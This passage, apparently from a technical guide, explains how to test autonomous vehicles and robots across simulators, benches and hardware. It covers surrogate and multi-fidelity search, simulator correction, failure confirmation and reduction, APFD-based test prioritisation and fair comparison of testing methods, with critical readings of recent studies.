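*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes a method that also checks the surrogate. The tester searches the surrogate for an input that causes a violation, then runs that input on the original system. If the system passes, the tester refits the surrogate and searches again. This removes false alarms but doesn't reveal missed failures, because the tester never runs inputs that the surrogate scores as safe.

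A surrogate can also make a search worse. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tested driving software with a surrogate that replaced a detailed simulator whenever the surrogate predicted a clear pass or failure. When a pedestrian crossed the road, the search found an average of 164 failures per campaign, compared with 76 using the detailed simulator alone. But when another car cut in ahead, it found only 88, compared with 129. The surrogate let the search consider more than twice as many cut-in cases, so wrong predictions probably misdirected it.

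### Correcting the simulator's margin

A surrogate has to learn the system's whole behaviour from its training runs. A simulator already contains much of the physics, so a tester with few hardware runs can use them to learn only where the simulator is wrong. Kennedy and O'Hagan published the standard model for this in 2000:

hardware margin = ρ × simulator margin + δ

Here ρ is a scaling factor and δ is the learned difference, which can vary with the inputs. Suppose a simulator of the invented car understates the effect of every perturbation.

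| Perturbation | Simulator margin (m) | Bench margin (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Range reads 1 m long | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Brake command arrives 0.1 s late | 1.8 | 1.0 |

Each drop of 0.8 m in the simulator corresponds to 1 m on the bench, so ρ = 1/0.8 = 1.25. In the unperturbed run, 1.25 × 3.4 = 4.25, so δ = 3 − 4.25 = −1.25. The tester now simulates a range reading that is 2 m too long together with a delay of 0.08 s, and the simulated car stops with 0.52 m to spare. The corrected margin is

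1.25 × 0.52 − 1.25 = −0.6 m.

This case passes in the simulator, but it should be among the first to go to the bench.

Three pairs of runs are too few to estimate ρ precisely on a noisy bench. If bench margins vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the standard error of ρ is 0.44. The tester can reduce it to about 0.05 by simulating the 26 screening runs already completed on the bench, which takes no extra bench time.

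Modelling δ as a Gaussian process also gives a standard deviation for each corrected margin, so the tester can use Bayesian optimisation to choose the next bench run. The standard deviation is largest for perturbations unlike any already tested on the bench. If no altered camera image has been tested yet, one may be worth running even if its corrected margin looks comfortable.

Adjusting the simulator's settings is also worth trying, but it cannot replace the correction. *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2025) points out that no setting closes the gap if the simulator omits an effect.

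Zhao, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Learning of Vehicle Controller Parameters via Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, used this model to tune the steering controller of a real Volkswagen Golf. They collected the simulated data first, then tried 17 settings on a test track. The best setting scored 0.258 on a measure based mainly on tracking error, where lower is better. Manual tuning had scored 0.351, and the best setting from simulation scored 0.282 on the real car.

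The best setting was the first one tried, before the model had any data from the real car, so the learned difference cannot explain that result. The evidence that the model saves runs comes from simulated comparisons, where it converged faster than Bayesian optimisation without the low-fidelity data. The advantage shrank as those data became less accurate. On the track, the car failed to complete the lap with five of the 17 settings. This was a drawback for tuning, but a tester who used the same model to minimise the safety margin would be looking for such failures.

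### Choosing a simulator for each case

A tester who has several simulators, or a single simulator with adjustable detail, can use the search algorithm to set the level of detail for each case. *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues, 2026) varies how many times per second a driving simulator updates its world. A surrogate model predicts a scenario's result at every rate, and the search uses the lowest rate whose predicted result is close enough to the one predicted at the highest rate.

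In one study, ordinary Bayesian optimisation relied too heavily on runs at lower rates early in the search, when it had little detailed data to check them against. A modified version therefore forces a certain share of runs to use the highest rate, which improved cost-effectiveness by up to 16.8%.

Sorokin and colleagues used pairs of separate simulators, one simple and one detailed. They ran 592 scenarios in both and trained classifiers to predict whether the two would agree on pass or fail. During the search, they ran a scenario in the simple simulator only if the classifier's score for agreement was above 0.8. They then checked the reported failures in the detailed simulator. The table shows averages over six campaigns.

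| Scenario | Failures found, detailed simulator only | Failures found, both simulators | Reduction in detailed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for a pedestrian | 76 | 247 | 33% |
| Another car cuts in | 129 | 177 | 32% |
| Lane change on a motorway | 16 | 44 | 23% |

Overall, the method found 2.1 times as many failures with 31% fewer detailed runs. The reduction is somewhat overstated because the count of detailed runs must leave out some that confirmed failures. In the braking scenario, the six campaigns found 1,481 confirmed failures, more than the 1,447 detailed runs counted.

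Most of the gain in the table came from using both simulators rather than from the classifier. Using the classifier to choose between them found only 17% to 22% more failures than choosing at random. In the lane-change scenario, random choice would therefore have found about 36 failures, more than twice as many as the detailed simulator alone.

Training is also slow. Collecting the paired runs for the braking software took 7.4 hours. Spreading this time over six three-hour campaigns raises the average time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds. For a single campaign, the average would be 152 seconds, slightly worse than the 142 seconds for the detailed simulator alone. On the invented bench, 592 paired runs would take 197 hours, nearly twice the available time, so the method is better suited to choosing between two simulators than between a simulator and hardware.

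The simple simulators missed at least three-quarters of the failures in the paired runs. The paper's percentages appear to mix up the two driving systems, but this minimum holds on any reading. Even with the classifier deciding which passes to trust, a later check found that 20% of the sampled passes in the braking scenario and 16% in the lane change were failures in the detailed simulator.

### Patches of noise on a rover's camera

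Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, extended their testing from a neural network to a real robot. The robot, a small wheeled LeoRover, follows a track marked with coloured tape. A neural network converts its camera images into speed and steering commands. Each perturbation adds random noise to the images in up to ten small circles, which together cover less than 10% of the pixels.

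Their search has four steps:

1. Group 16,048 recorded images by appearance and by the robot's movement, and keep one from each group. This leaves 51 images.
2. Calculate an attribution map for each image, which scores how much each pixel contributes to the network's output, and add the maps together.
3. Take a stored perturbation and add, remove, move or resize a circle, favouring the parts of the image with high scores for new positions.
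4. Measure the average change in steering over the 51 images. Store the new perturbation unless an existing one changes the steering at least as much with no more altered pixels. Then return to step 3.

The search never simulates the robot, which is why 1,000 rounds took only about 1.6 hours on a laptop. But a large change in steering on recorded images doesn't always make the robot fail, so the researchers ran the stored perturbations in Gazebo, a robot simulator, and counted a failure whenever the simulated rover left the track. Thirty searches with the full method produced 600 perturbations, and the researchers simulated each perturbation twice.

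| Search method | Median share causing a simulated failure | Median search time |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided, 51 images | 53.85% | 3,752 s |
| Evolutionary, one image | 50.0% | 2,920 s |
| Evolutionary, 51 images | 57.5% | 4,556 s |
| Evolutionary, 51 images and attribution map | 70.0% | 5,915 s |

Most of the improvement came from the attribution map. Without it, evolutionary search on 51 images was not significantly better than unguided search. The guided search took 58% longer, but an extra 36 minutes on a laptop is minor compared with time on a robot. A bigger obstacle may be that this kind of attribution map requires the network's internal gradients, which a supplier may not provide.

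Sohail and colleagues then chose 60 of the 600 perturbations to test on the real robot. Thirty had caused a simulated failure, ten quickly, ten after an intermediate time and ten slowly. The other 30 had passed, ten each with small, intermediate and large numbers of altered pixels. The researchers ran each perturbation once on the robot and compared the result with both simulated runs, giving 120 comparisons.

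| | Robot left the track | Robot stayed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated rover left the track** | 58 | 3 |
| **Simulated rover stayed on the track** | 28 | 31 |

The simulator's precision is 58/(58 + 3) = 0.95 and its recall is 58/(58 + 28) = 0.67. These figures come from only 60 robot runs, 43 of which ended in failure.

Perturbations that made the simulated rover fail sooner also tended to make the real one fail sooner, with a correlation of 0.62. The published p-value of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ is what 58 independent results would give, but only 27 perturbations failed in both settings. With 27 results, the p-value would be about 0.0006, which is still good evidence of a correlation. The fastest and slowest failures were deliberately chosen, which probably raised the correlation. Even so, a tester could reasonably start the hardware runs with the cases that fail soonest in simulation.

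### Recall for all 600 perturbations

The researchers chose the 60 cases so that half were simulated failures. Among all 600 perturbations, the share was roughly 70%, an approximation because the paper reports only the median across searches. The raw recall of 0.67 therefore doesn't describe the whole set. To estimate recall for all 600, we can weight the robot's failure rate among simulated failures and among the other cases by the actual size of each group.

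| Simulated result | Perturbations | Failure rate on the robot | Expected robot failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 420 | 58/61 = 95.1% | 399 |
| Pass | 180 | 28/59 = 47.5% | 85 |

The estimated recall is 399/(399 + 85) = 0.82. Precision stays at 0.95, because it depends only on the simulated failures.

The higher recall doesn't make a simulated pass safer to trust, since nearly half of the passes still failed on the robot. If a more robust controller had failed on only 5% of perturbations in simulation, the same robot failure rates among simulated passes and simulated failures would give a recall of about 0.10. A tester who borrows a figure from this study should therefore use the failure rate among passes rather than the recall.

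That rate is uncertain too. It comes from about 30 perturbations, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 28% to 66%, and the researchers didn't choose the cases within each group at random. The simulated track was also a large oval with long straights, while the real one was U-shaped with tighter turns, so some perturbations may have passed in simulation only because the oval was easier. A tester who wants to measure a simulator's accuracy should use the same scenario in simulation and on the real track.

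The estimate also shows that filtering by simulation saved few robot runs in this case. About 81% of the 600 perturbations would have made the robot fail, so a tester choosing at random would need about 12 runs to find ten failures, compared with between 10 and 11 when choosing only simulated failures. The filter would help much more with a controller that rarely fails.

### Sending simulator passes to the bench

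If Sohail and colleagues had used all 60 robot runs on perturbations that caused failures in simulation, they could have expected about 57 robot failures instead of 43. But they would have missed the roughly 14 robot failures from perturbations that looked harmless in simulation, and would not have learned that such failures were common.

Testers should run some of the cases that pass in simulation on hardware, and choose at least some of those cases at random. In the invented campaign, the tester can use the 60 reserve runs for this. The tester already redraws any reserve case with a predicted margin below 1 m, and the corrected simulator can now supply that prediction. The table shows the chance of finding at least one failure among randomly chosen simulator passes.

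| Share of simulator passes that fail on hardware | 5 runs | 20 runs | 60 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47%, as on the rover | 96% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 16%, as in the lane-change scenario | 58% | 97% | Over 99% |
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 70% |

Twenty runs are enough to detect a simulator as unreliable as those in the two studies. If several of the 20 fail, the tester should stop using simulated passes to rule out cases, although simulated failures can still suggest cases to try. If none fails, the simulator may still miss a small failure region, so the other 40 reserve runs are still useful.

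Random pairs of real and simulated runs can also correct a simulated average. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, add the average difference between the paired real and simulated results to the simulated average. If 4% of simulated runs fail, and 60 paired runs produce three more failures on hardware than in simulation, the corrected rate is 4% + 3/60 = 9%. Their method needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials to estimate a robot arm's performance with the same precision. The pairs must be drawn at random from all cases, so a reserve that excludes predicted failures would be unsuitable.

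### Timing, sensors and brakes

Testers usually promote cases through several stages, each of which replaces part of the simulation with something real.

| Stage | What becomes real | Problems that may first appear |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | The control software | Coding errors |
| Processor-in-the-loop | The processor that runs it | Slow computation, lack of memory |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The complete control unit and its communications | Late messages, tasks that delay one another |
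| Whole device | All the sensors and actuators, and the road | Reflections, sensor noise, weak brakes |

*An Empirical Evaluation of White-box and Black-box Test Case Prioritization Techniques* notes that many teams skip the processor stage. They may then need expensive bench runs to find timing problems that would have shown up on a processor on a desk.

A simulator can completely miss timing problems. If the simulated world pauses while the control software calculates, the hypothetical car always stops with 3 m to spare, however long the calculation takes. On the real control unit, an extra 0.15 s of computing would use up that margin. *Event-Driven Simulation for Rapid Iterative Development of Distributed Space Flight Software* (2025) lists memory use, running time, networking and process scheduling as sources of defects that hardware tests often catch and simulations miss. Testers should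 therefore run cases that load the processor or the network on hardware, even if their simulated margins are large.

Simulated tests are less reliable when the simulator gives the software cleaner sensor data than it will receive in use. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, said that lighting, shadows and reflections are difficult to reproduce. A simulator that is good enough for testing a car's planning software may be unsuitable for testing its perception software.

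Hardware limits can also force engineers to change the controller. In *Real-time Testing of Satellite Attitude Control With a Reaction Wheel Hardware-In-the-Loop Platform* (2025), researchers moved a satellite's controller from simulation to a bench with a real reaction wheel, which spins to turn the satellite. They had to reduce one controller setting tenfold. If this happens in a test campaign, the tester should repeat the simulations with the new settings, because the old ranking was based on the previous ones.

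The bench can also miss failures, because it still simulates the brakes and the road. If the real brakes slowed the car at 7.5 m/s² instead of 8, the stopping distance from 20 m/s would grow by about 1.7 m. Every bench margin would then be too large by that amount, and a case that passed with 1 m to spare would end in a collision on the road. A few bench passes, preferably including some with small margins, should therefore go to the test track along with the failures.

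When two stages disagree, the tester should first repeat the simulation several times, which takes only seconds. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) explains that small differences in timing and rounding can make identical inputs produce different results. This happened with the rover too. Each perturbation was simulated twice, and 61 of the runs failed. Because 61 is odd, at least one perturbation must have failed in one run and passed in the other.

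If simulation and hardware still disagree, the simulator may have a defect. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) used simulation to choose a safe operating point for a real vehicle, then compared measurements from the vehicle with simulated runs. The simulator's errors in sideways acceleration and body roll were inconsistent with each other, because a vehicle that accelerates harder sideways also rolls more. Neither the measurements nor the simulated runs alone revealed the defect. After fixing such a defect, the tester can rerun thousands of simulated cases overnight and revise the list of bench tests.

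## Confirming failures and ordering repeat tests

A collision on the bench is at first only an apparent failure. The controller may be at fault, but the bench may also have injected the wrong value or measured the margin incorrectly. Suppose one search run in the invented campaign ends with a margin of −1.3 m after combining five perturbations: a range reading 1.8 m too long, a brake command 0.09 s late, a speed reading 0.2 m/s too low, a dimmed camera image and a small error in the steering angle.

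### Saving, replaying and repeating the run

The tester should save the evidence before resetting the bench, because a reset can clear the controller's memory. The record should include the injected values and the values the controller used, all with timestamps. It should also include the software versions, settings, random seeds, fault log, temperature and supply voltage. The previous test should be recorded too, in case the controller carried data over from it.

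The tester should next replay the run from the same starting state. The same perturbations should be applied to a live simulation of the road, because recorded sensor readings would not change when the vehicle brakes. Starting each perturbation at a fixed distance from the obstacle, instead of at a fixed time, also helps keep a small delay in starting the run from changing the test.

Then the tester should check the bench with an unperturbed run, which should leave a margin of about 3 m. If that run and the last two start-of-day checks average 2.2 m, the bench probably reads about 0.8 m low, and a true margin of 0.5 m could look like a collision. The tester should also compare the injected and received values, and check that the injector did not add a delay of its own.

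Further repeats give an estimate of how often the failure occurs. The original run should not count towards this estimate, because the tester selected it for having failed. If three of ten repeats fail, the estimated rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 65%. Ten passes would not show that the controller is free of the fault, because a failure that occurs in 5% of runs has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten repeats.

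The margins of the repeats give a second estimate of the failure rate. If the margins of five repeats average 0.4 m with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, a normal distribution implies a failure rate of about 21%, even if all five runs passed. This estimate is useless if the margins fall into two clusters, such as one near 3 m and one near −5 m. Two clusters would suggest that the controller sometimes takes a different path through its software.

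### Reducing the perturbation

The failing run has five perturbations, and some of them may have nothing to do with the collision. The tester can remove them in groups and keep each removal that leaves the failure in place. Without noise, the results would be:

| Perturbations kept | Margin (m) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All five | −1.2 | Starting point |
| Range, delay, speed | −1.2 | The collision does not need the camera or steering errors |
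| Range, delay | −0.6 | It does not need the speed error |
| Range | 1.2 | It needs the delay |
| Delay | 1.2 | It needs the range error |

On the real bench, where the standard deviation is 0.5 m, the run with only the range error and the delay would pass about 12% of the time, so the tester should repeat a surprising pass before putting a perturbation back.

The two remaining perturbations may also be larger than necessary. Measuring the margin at two strengths and drawing a line between them gives an estimate of the smallest strength that causes a failure. This works better than lowering the strength step by step until the car passes, because noise determines the result near the boundary. The margin is −0.6 m at full strength and 1.2 m at half strength, so the line crosses zero at 83% of full strength, or a range error of 1.5 m and a delay of 0.075 s. With three runs at each strength,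 the standard error of this estimate is about 6 percentage points.

Reducing a test can also replace the original failure with a different one. Suppose the range sensor reads 2 m too long, the camera estimate is 3.5 m too long, and the brake command is 0.1 s late. The two distance readings differ by only 1.5 m, so the controller uses the range sensor and the margin is −1 m. If the tester removes the range error, the readings differ by 3.5 m. The controller then discards the accurate range reading and relies on the camera, and the margin falls to −2.5 m. The car still crashes, but for a different reason. After each removal, the tester should check the log to confirm that the controller used the same sensor and issued its commands in the same order.

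The reduced test makes the cause easier to find. Here, two permitted errors together use up a reserve of only 3 m. Engineers can test this explanation by raising the reserve to 5 m, which should add 2 m to the margin, then restoring the old value to see whether the collision returns.

### Fifty collisions with two causes

Replaying, checking and reducing one failure this way takes about 15 runs, so the 31 runs reserved for confirmation are enough for two failures. If the search has recorded 50 collisions, the tester first has to group them using the saved logs.

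The most useful logs show the sequence of events inside the controller. For example, the controller may have braked late in one group of collisions because it accepted a range reading that was too long, while in another group it may have discarded an accurate range reading and trusted the camera. The tester can confirm one collision from each group, then replay a second to check that the collisions in the group have the same cause.

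Grouping by input or by visible result is easier but less reliable. A road-testing method in the programme of the software-engineering conference SANER (2026) clusters roads with similar features and keeps representatives of each cluster. This removes redundant tests, but two similar roads can expose different defects. Rahman and Eisty (2025), in *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, group an image classifier's mistakes by the true and predicted labels, so every 7 misread as a 1 has the same fault type. Ten digits give 90 possible types. The equivalent label for the braking car would be "collision", which would put all 50 cases in one group.

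A repair provides a stronger check. If one narrow change makes 40 of the 50 cases pass, those 40 may share a cause. A broader change, such as raising the reserve to 5 m, would hide both kinds of collision in many cases. Making the controller keep the range reading whenever it is shorter than the camera estimate would stop the collisions in which the controller wrongly trusts the camera, but not those caused by a range reading that is too long and a late command.

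The tester should then report two defects and 50 failing runs. Reporting 50 discoveries would favor a search that stays close to the first collision it finds.

### Updating the ranking

A confirmed failure should raise the priority only of the perturbations that remain after the reduction. In the example, the range error and the delay move up as a pair, while the camera and steering errors keep their existing priority even though they were present in the run.

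The tester would learn little by producing more collisions with the same pair, so the search should skip combinations that the known defect explains. The tester can use the freed runs to test other inputs that might use up the same reserve, such as the speed reading. If the bench caused the failure, the tester should repair the bench and rerun any screening tests that the fault affected.

A repair changes the ranking again. With a 5 m reserve, every pair of errors now passes. At their limits, the range error and delay together leave a margin of 1 m, and either one combined with a speed reading 1 m/s too low leaves 0.26 m. All three errors together still use 6.74 m and leave a margin of −1.74 m, so that combination should move to the top of the ranking.

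### Scoring an order of stored tests

The reduced failures and the tests that passed narrowly are worth storing. In regression testing, engineers rerun such tests after a software change to check that the repair works and nothing else has broken. If the bench is free for only one night, the order of the tests determines which ones they run.

The standard score for an order is the average percentage of faults detected (APFD):

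APFD = 1 − (TF₁ + … + TFₘ)/(nm) + 1/(2n)

Here n is the number of tests, m is the number of faults, and TFᵢ is the position of the first test that detects fault i. With ten tests and three faults, first detections at positions 1, 3 and 5 give a score of 1 − 9/30 + 1/20 = 0.75. First detections at positions 4, 8 and 10 give a score of 1 − 22/30 + 1/20 ≈ 0.32.

If exactly one test detects each fault, a random order averages 0.5 and a perfect order scores 1 − m/(2n), which is 0.85 in this example. The best possible score depends on how many tests fail, so scores from different sets of tests are hard to compare.

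Many studies use m for the number of failing tests, which can reverse a comparison. Suppose four of ten tests fail, three because of defect A and one because of defect B.

| Positions of A's tests | Position of B's test | APFD counting failing tests | APFD counting defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 10 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 1, 9, 10 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The second order is better for engineers, who learn about both defects after two tests.

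Another version of the score accounts for the duration of each test and the severity of each fault:

APFD_C = [f₁(R₁ − t₁/2) + … + fₘ(Rₘ − tₘ/2)] / [T(f₁ + … + fₘ)]

T is the duration of the whole set, and fᵢ is the severity of fault i. tᵢ is the duration of the first test that detects fault i, and Rᵢ is the time left when that test starts. If all tests have the same duration and all faults have the same severity, the result is the ordinary APFD.

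Suppose a set has three 20-minute tests and one 60-minute test. A short test detects needless braking (severity 1), and the long test detects a collision (severity 3).

| Order | APFD | With duration | With duration and severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless braking first, collision last | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Collision first, needless braking second | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

With duration alone, the two orders tie. Severity breaks the tie, so the team should fix the severity values before it compares orders.

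### SDC-Prioritizer

*Single and Multi-objective Test Cases Prioritization for Self-driving Cars in Virtual Environments* describes SDC-Prioritizer, an early tool that orders self-driving-car tests using 16 features of each simulated road, without needing to know which tests failed before. The features include the road's length, the number of left and right turns, and the average, smallest and largest turn angles. The researchers condensed the 16 features into ten to remove overlap. A test failed if the car went more than 2 m from the centre of its lane.

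The tool searches for an order with a genetic algorithm, an evolutionary search that also combines parts of earlier solutions. It starts with 100 random orders and repeats these steps 4,000 times:

1. Score each order on two aims, running varied roads early and running short tests early.
2. Favour orders that no other order beats on both aims.
3. Combine two of them by taking the first part of one and adding the missing tests in the sequence of the other.
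4. Sometimes swap two tests, move one, or reverse a section.

At the end, the tool picks the order that comes closest to the best values found for both aims.

The measure of variety compares each road only with the one just before it, so an order that alternated between sharp bends and straight roads would score well while repeating the same two kinds of test. A simpler greedy method in the study avoids this by choosing the road that differs most on average from all those already chosen, relative to its running time.

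Across three datasets, the duration-aware score averaged about 0.82 for the genetic algorithm, 0.80 for the greedy method and 0.50 for random orders. In the smallest dataset, 312 of 1,178 tests failed. The genetic algorithm's order reached 234 of them in the first 20% of the running time, compared with 203 for the greedy order and 87 for the best random order. The counts for the second dataset are harder to believe, because a random order should reach about 500 of its 2,543 failing tests in that time, but the reported number is 154.

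Ordering the largest dataset took less than 25 minutes, while running it took 106 hours. The greedy method was about five times faster and nearly as good, so it is a reasonable first choice for a small set.

The study measured how early each order reached tests already known to fail. It did not change the software and look for new faults. The researchers also ran 50 of the tests ten times each but report only that the running times hardly varied, not whether the same tests failed each time.

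### The 2026 competitions

Newer tools learn from past results which roads are likely to cause a failure. The latest competition at SBFT, a workshop on search-based and fuzz testing, was held in April 2026 for tools that order simulated driving tests. *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Fulcini and colleagues, 2026) reports a single entrant, ITEP4SDC. It divides each road into segments and feeds their curvature, angle and length to a neural network that predicts whether the car will leave its lane. *ICST Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Starace and colleagues, 2026) describes a sister competition with four entrants at the ICST conference.

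| Tool | Competition | Mean APFD | Share of test sets it could order |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadFury | ICST | 0.80 | 100% |
| ITEP4SDC | SBFT | 0.79 | 14.3% |
| EagleSemble | ICST | 0.78 | 14.5% |
| RTE4SDC | ICST | 0.77 | 100% |
| KSERESNET | ICST | 0.62 | 100% |
| Random order | Both | 0.50 | 100% |

The averages leave out the sets that a tool could not order. ITEP4SDC ordered only 5,941 of the 41,600 sets. With random orders for the rest, its average would have been about 0.54. RoadFury ordered every set, so its result is more convincing.

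RoadFury's 0.80 may also be close to the maximum. All the tests came from SensoDat, a collection of 32,580 simulated drives. In an earlier contest, about 38% of a random selection of SensoDat tests failed. If the 2026 sets had the same share of failures, even a perfect order would average about 0.81.

These scores may not hold for new roads or a new controller. Gullu, Shah and Pfahl (2026) trained the network in *ITEP4SDC at the SBFT 2026 Tool Competition* on SensoDat, so its training data may include some of the competition's tests. The organisers also count each failing test as a separate fault. Their duration-aware formula adds 1/(2m), for m faults, where the usual one would add 1/(2n), for n tests of equal duration. In the earlier example with ten tests and three faults, this would raise the score from 0.75 to 0.87.

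The earlier contest shows why ordering is safer than selecting a subset. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) evaluated five tools on picking tests that would fail. About 80% of the tests picked by the winner, ITS4SDC, on which ITEP4SDC builds, did fail. Based on the average numbers of tests, ITS4SDC found roughly 55 of the 69 failures in each set and left out the other 14. About 74% of the tests picked by another tool, DRVN, failed, but it picked so few that it found only about 10 failures. An ordering tool puts doubtful tests later, so the laboratory can still run them if time allows.

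### Ordering inputs for a classifier

Some ordering methods look for misclassified images instead of failed drives. The best known is DeepGini, which Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, designed for image classifiers. It runs every image through the network and puts those with the most evenly spread probabilities first. The score is

1 − (p₁² + … + p_N²)

where p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the network gives to the N possible classes. An image with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.5, while one with 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.18 and comes later.

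This saves the work of labelling images with the correct answer, but it saves no test runs, because the network has to process every image before they can be ranked. Labelling can take far more effort than running the tests. Feng and colleagues mention that labelling ImageNet took more than 49,000 workers about nine years.

DeepGini also ranks confident mistakes low. If a printed pattern on a stop sign makes a two-class network assign 95% probability to the wrong class, the image scores only 0.095. Even when DeepGini correctly predicts a misclassification, that misclassification is only a component-level error.

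Rahman and Eisty's learning-based method needs only the label that the network returns, not its probabilities. It has four steps:

1. Train a small network to imitate the one under test.
2. Make many copies of the imitation with slightly altered weights or neurons.
3. Run each adversarial image through the copies until there is enough evidence to select or discard it.
4. Test the selected images on the original network, starting with those selected earliest.

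An image whose label changes in many copies of the network probably lies near the boundary between two classes, where the original is also likely to make mistakes.

The published results are weaker than the paper's claims. The researchers tested two networks on small images of digits and clothing, and their method had the highest fault-detection rate in 12 of 24 comparisons. In one comparison, it found 95% of the misclassified images and random selection found 87%. The network misclassified only 42% of the images, so random selection could reach 87% only if the subset contained about 87% of all the images. Two of the other published rates are above 1, which is impossible under the paper's formula. The method's APFD was between 0.49 and 0.51 throughout, about the same as a random order.

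### Choosing a method for the bench

The choice depends mainly on what the tester already knows about the stored tests.

| Method | Suitable use |
|---|---|
| Variety and running time, as in SDC-Prioritizer | Many driving tests with measurable features but no useful failure records |
| Predicted failure, as in RoadFury | A large set of driving tests, with many past results from similar roads and a similar controller |
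| DeepGini | Many unlabelled images and a classifier that reports its probabilities |
| Learning-based ordering | A classifier that reports only labels, after a trial against random order |

The invented laboratory has too few stored tests to train a failure predictor. It can instead estimate each test's chance of failing after the change, multiply by severity, and divide by running time. A 20-minute collision test with a 20% chance of failing and a severity of 3 has a priority of 0.2 × 3/20 = 0.03. A 60-minute test with the same severity and a 30% chance of failing scores 0.015, so it should come later.

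The chances are judgements informed by evidence from the campaign. Tests of a recent repair, tests that passed narrowly and tests that use the changed software should start high, but the unperturbed run should still come first. Tests left out one night should move up the next, or the laboratory may never run them.

The tester should also keep comparing margins. If a test left a margin of 1 m before the change and averages 0.2 m over several runs afterwards, it still counts as a pass in APFD, but the change has removed most of the car's margin.

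## Checking whether the ranking saved effort

Even if a prioritised campaign finds a collision, the ranking may have wasted time, because random testing might have found the same collision sooner. To find out, the tester has to compare the two methods with the same total effort, including the effort spent on ranking.

### Counting every hour

In the invented campaign, a 26-run screening leaves 274 runs for the search. Random testing needs no screening, and each run occupies the bench for only 14 minutes because the analysis can overlap with the next run. Random testing can therefore complete 428 runs in 100 hours. If 0.5% of the permitted combinations cause a failure, 428 random runs have an 88% chance of finding one. Allowing random testing only 274 runs would lower that estimate to 75%.

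Time lost to failed set-ups also counts as effort. If a search method often sends values that freeze the control unit, the hours spent restarting the unit are added to that method's total. The effort of building a model is harder to assign, because later campaigns may reuse the model. The tester can report the result both with and without that effort.

Preparing a method can take as much effort as the method saves. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) compared six ways of testing controllers trained by trial and reward. In one task, a simulated car has to build up enough speed to climb out of a valley. A method called MDPFuzz found its first failure after 96 tests on average, compared with 2,177 for random testing. But MDPFuzz first needs data from 2,000 passing tests, which the average of 96 evidently leaves out. Including them brings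 the total to 2,096, almost the same as for random testing. About 0.056% of random tests failed in this task, so collecting the 2,000 passing tests would itself turn up a failure about two-thirds of the time.

### Four measures

The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of comparison. A fixed-target comparison measures the effort each method needs to reach a goal, such as finding the first failure. A fixed-budget comparison measures how much each method achieves with the same effort. The two can favour different methods, as in this invented example.

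| Measure, with 100 bench hours for each method | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first confirmed failure | 14 hours | 37 hours |
| Distinct causes found per hour | 0.01 (one cause) | 0.03 (three causes) |
| Lowest margin reached | −3.4 m | −1.2 m |
| Recall of five known failures | 20% | 60% |

Method A found one collision early and used its remaining runs to make that collision more severe. Method B was slower but found more kinds of failure. The tester should choose the main measure before the comparison starts, because a measure chosen afterwards could favor either method.

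The time to the first confirmed failure should include the repeat runs that confirm it. Otherwise, a method that produces many false alarms will look fast. Testers should group the failing runs by cause before counting distinct causes, and compare those counts only between campaigns of equal length, because the easiest causes usually turn up first.

Noise distorts the lowest margin, so the tester should repeat that run several times and use the average of the repeats. Measuring recall requires a list of failures that doesn't depend on either method. DriveFI's recall is unknown because no such list exists for its simulated drives.

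### Planted defects and a small complete grid

Both methods should have the same perturbation limits and the same definition of failure. Each also needs repeated campaigns, because a single one may succeed by luck. Twenty campaigns per method, or 40 in total, would take 4,000 hours on the invented bench, but only 3 hours and 20 minutes in a simulator that takes one second per run. The tester can add random noise to the simulated margins so that the methods face the same difficulty as on the bench.

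Engineers can obtain known failures by planting defects in a copy of the controller. For example, they could make the car with two range sensors use the longer reading instead of the shorter one. The person who plants the defects shouldn't also choose or rank the inputs.

Another way is to test a small case exhaustively. Three inputs with five levels each have 125 combinations, which take about 42 hours on the bench. The tester can then replay any number of campaigns by looking up the stored margins.

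To find out which part of a method helps, the tester can remove one part at a time:

| Version | Inputs | How the tester chooses their values |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | Highest-ranked | Search |
| Without the ranking | All twelve | Search |
| Without the search | Highest-ranked | At random |
| Random testing | All twelve | At random |

If the second version does as well as the first, the ranking has saved no effort. The rover experiments used this comparison to show that most of the improvement came from the attribution map. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) applies it to Foresee, a tool that ranks risky points in simulated drives. Foresee found failures at a rate 129% higher than random testing, and its full risk ranking also did better than a ranking by proximity alone. The gain over random testing was 187% for one driving system but only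 37% for the other, so a result from one controller may not predict the result for another.

### Collisions that went unrecorded

If two methods record failures differently, one can appear better than the other when it isn't. In 2023, Haq and colleagues reported that MORLOT, a tester based on reinforcement learning, found more violations than random testing. MORLOT controls a pedestrian, the vehicle in front and the weather while a driving system follows a route in the simulator CARLA.

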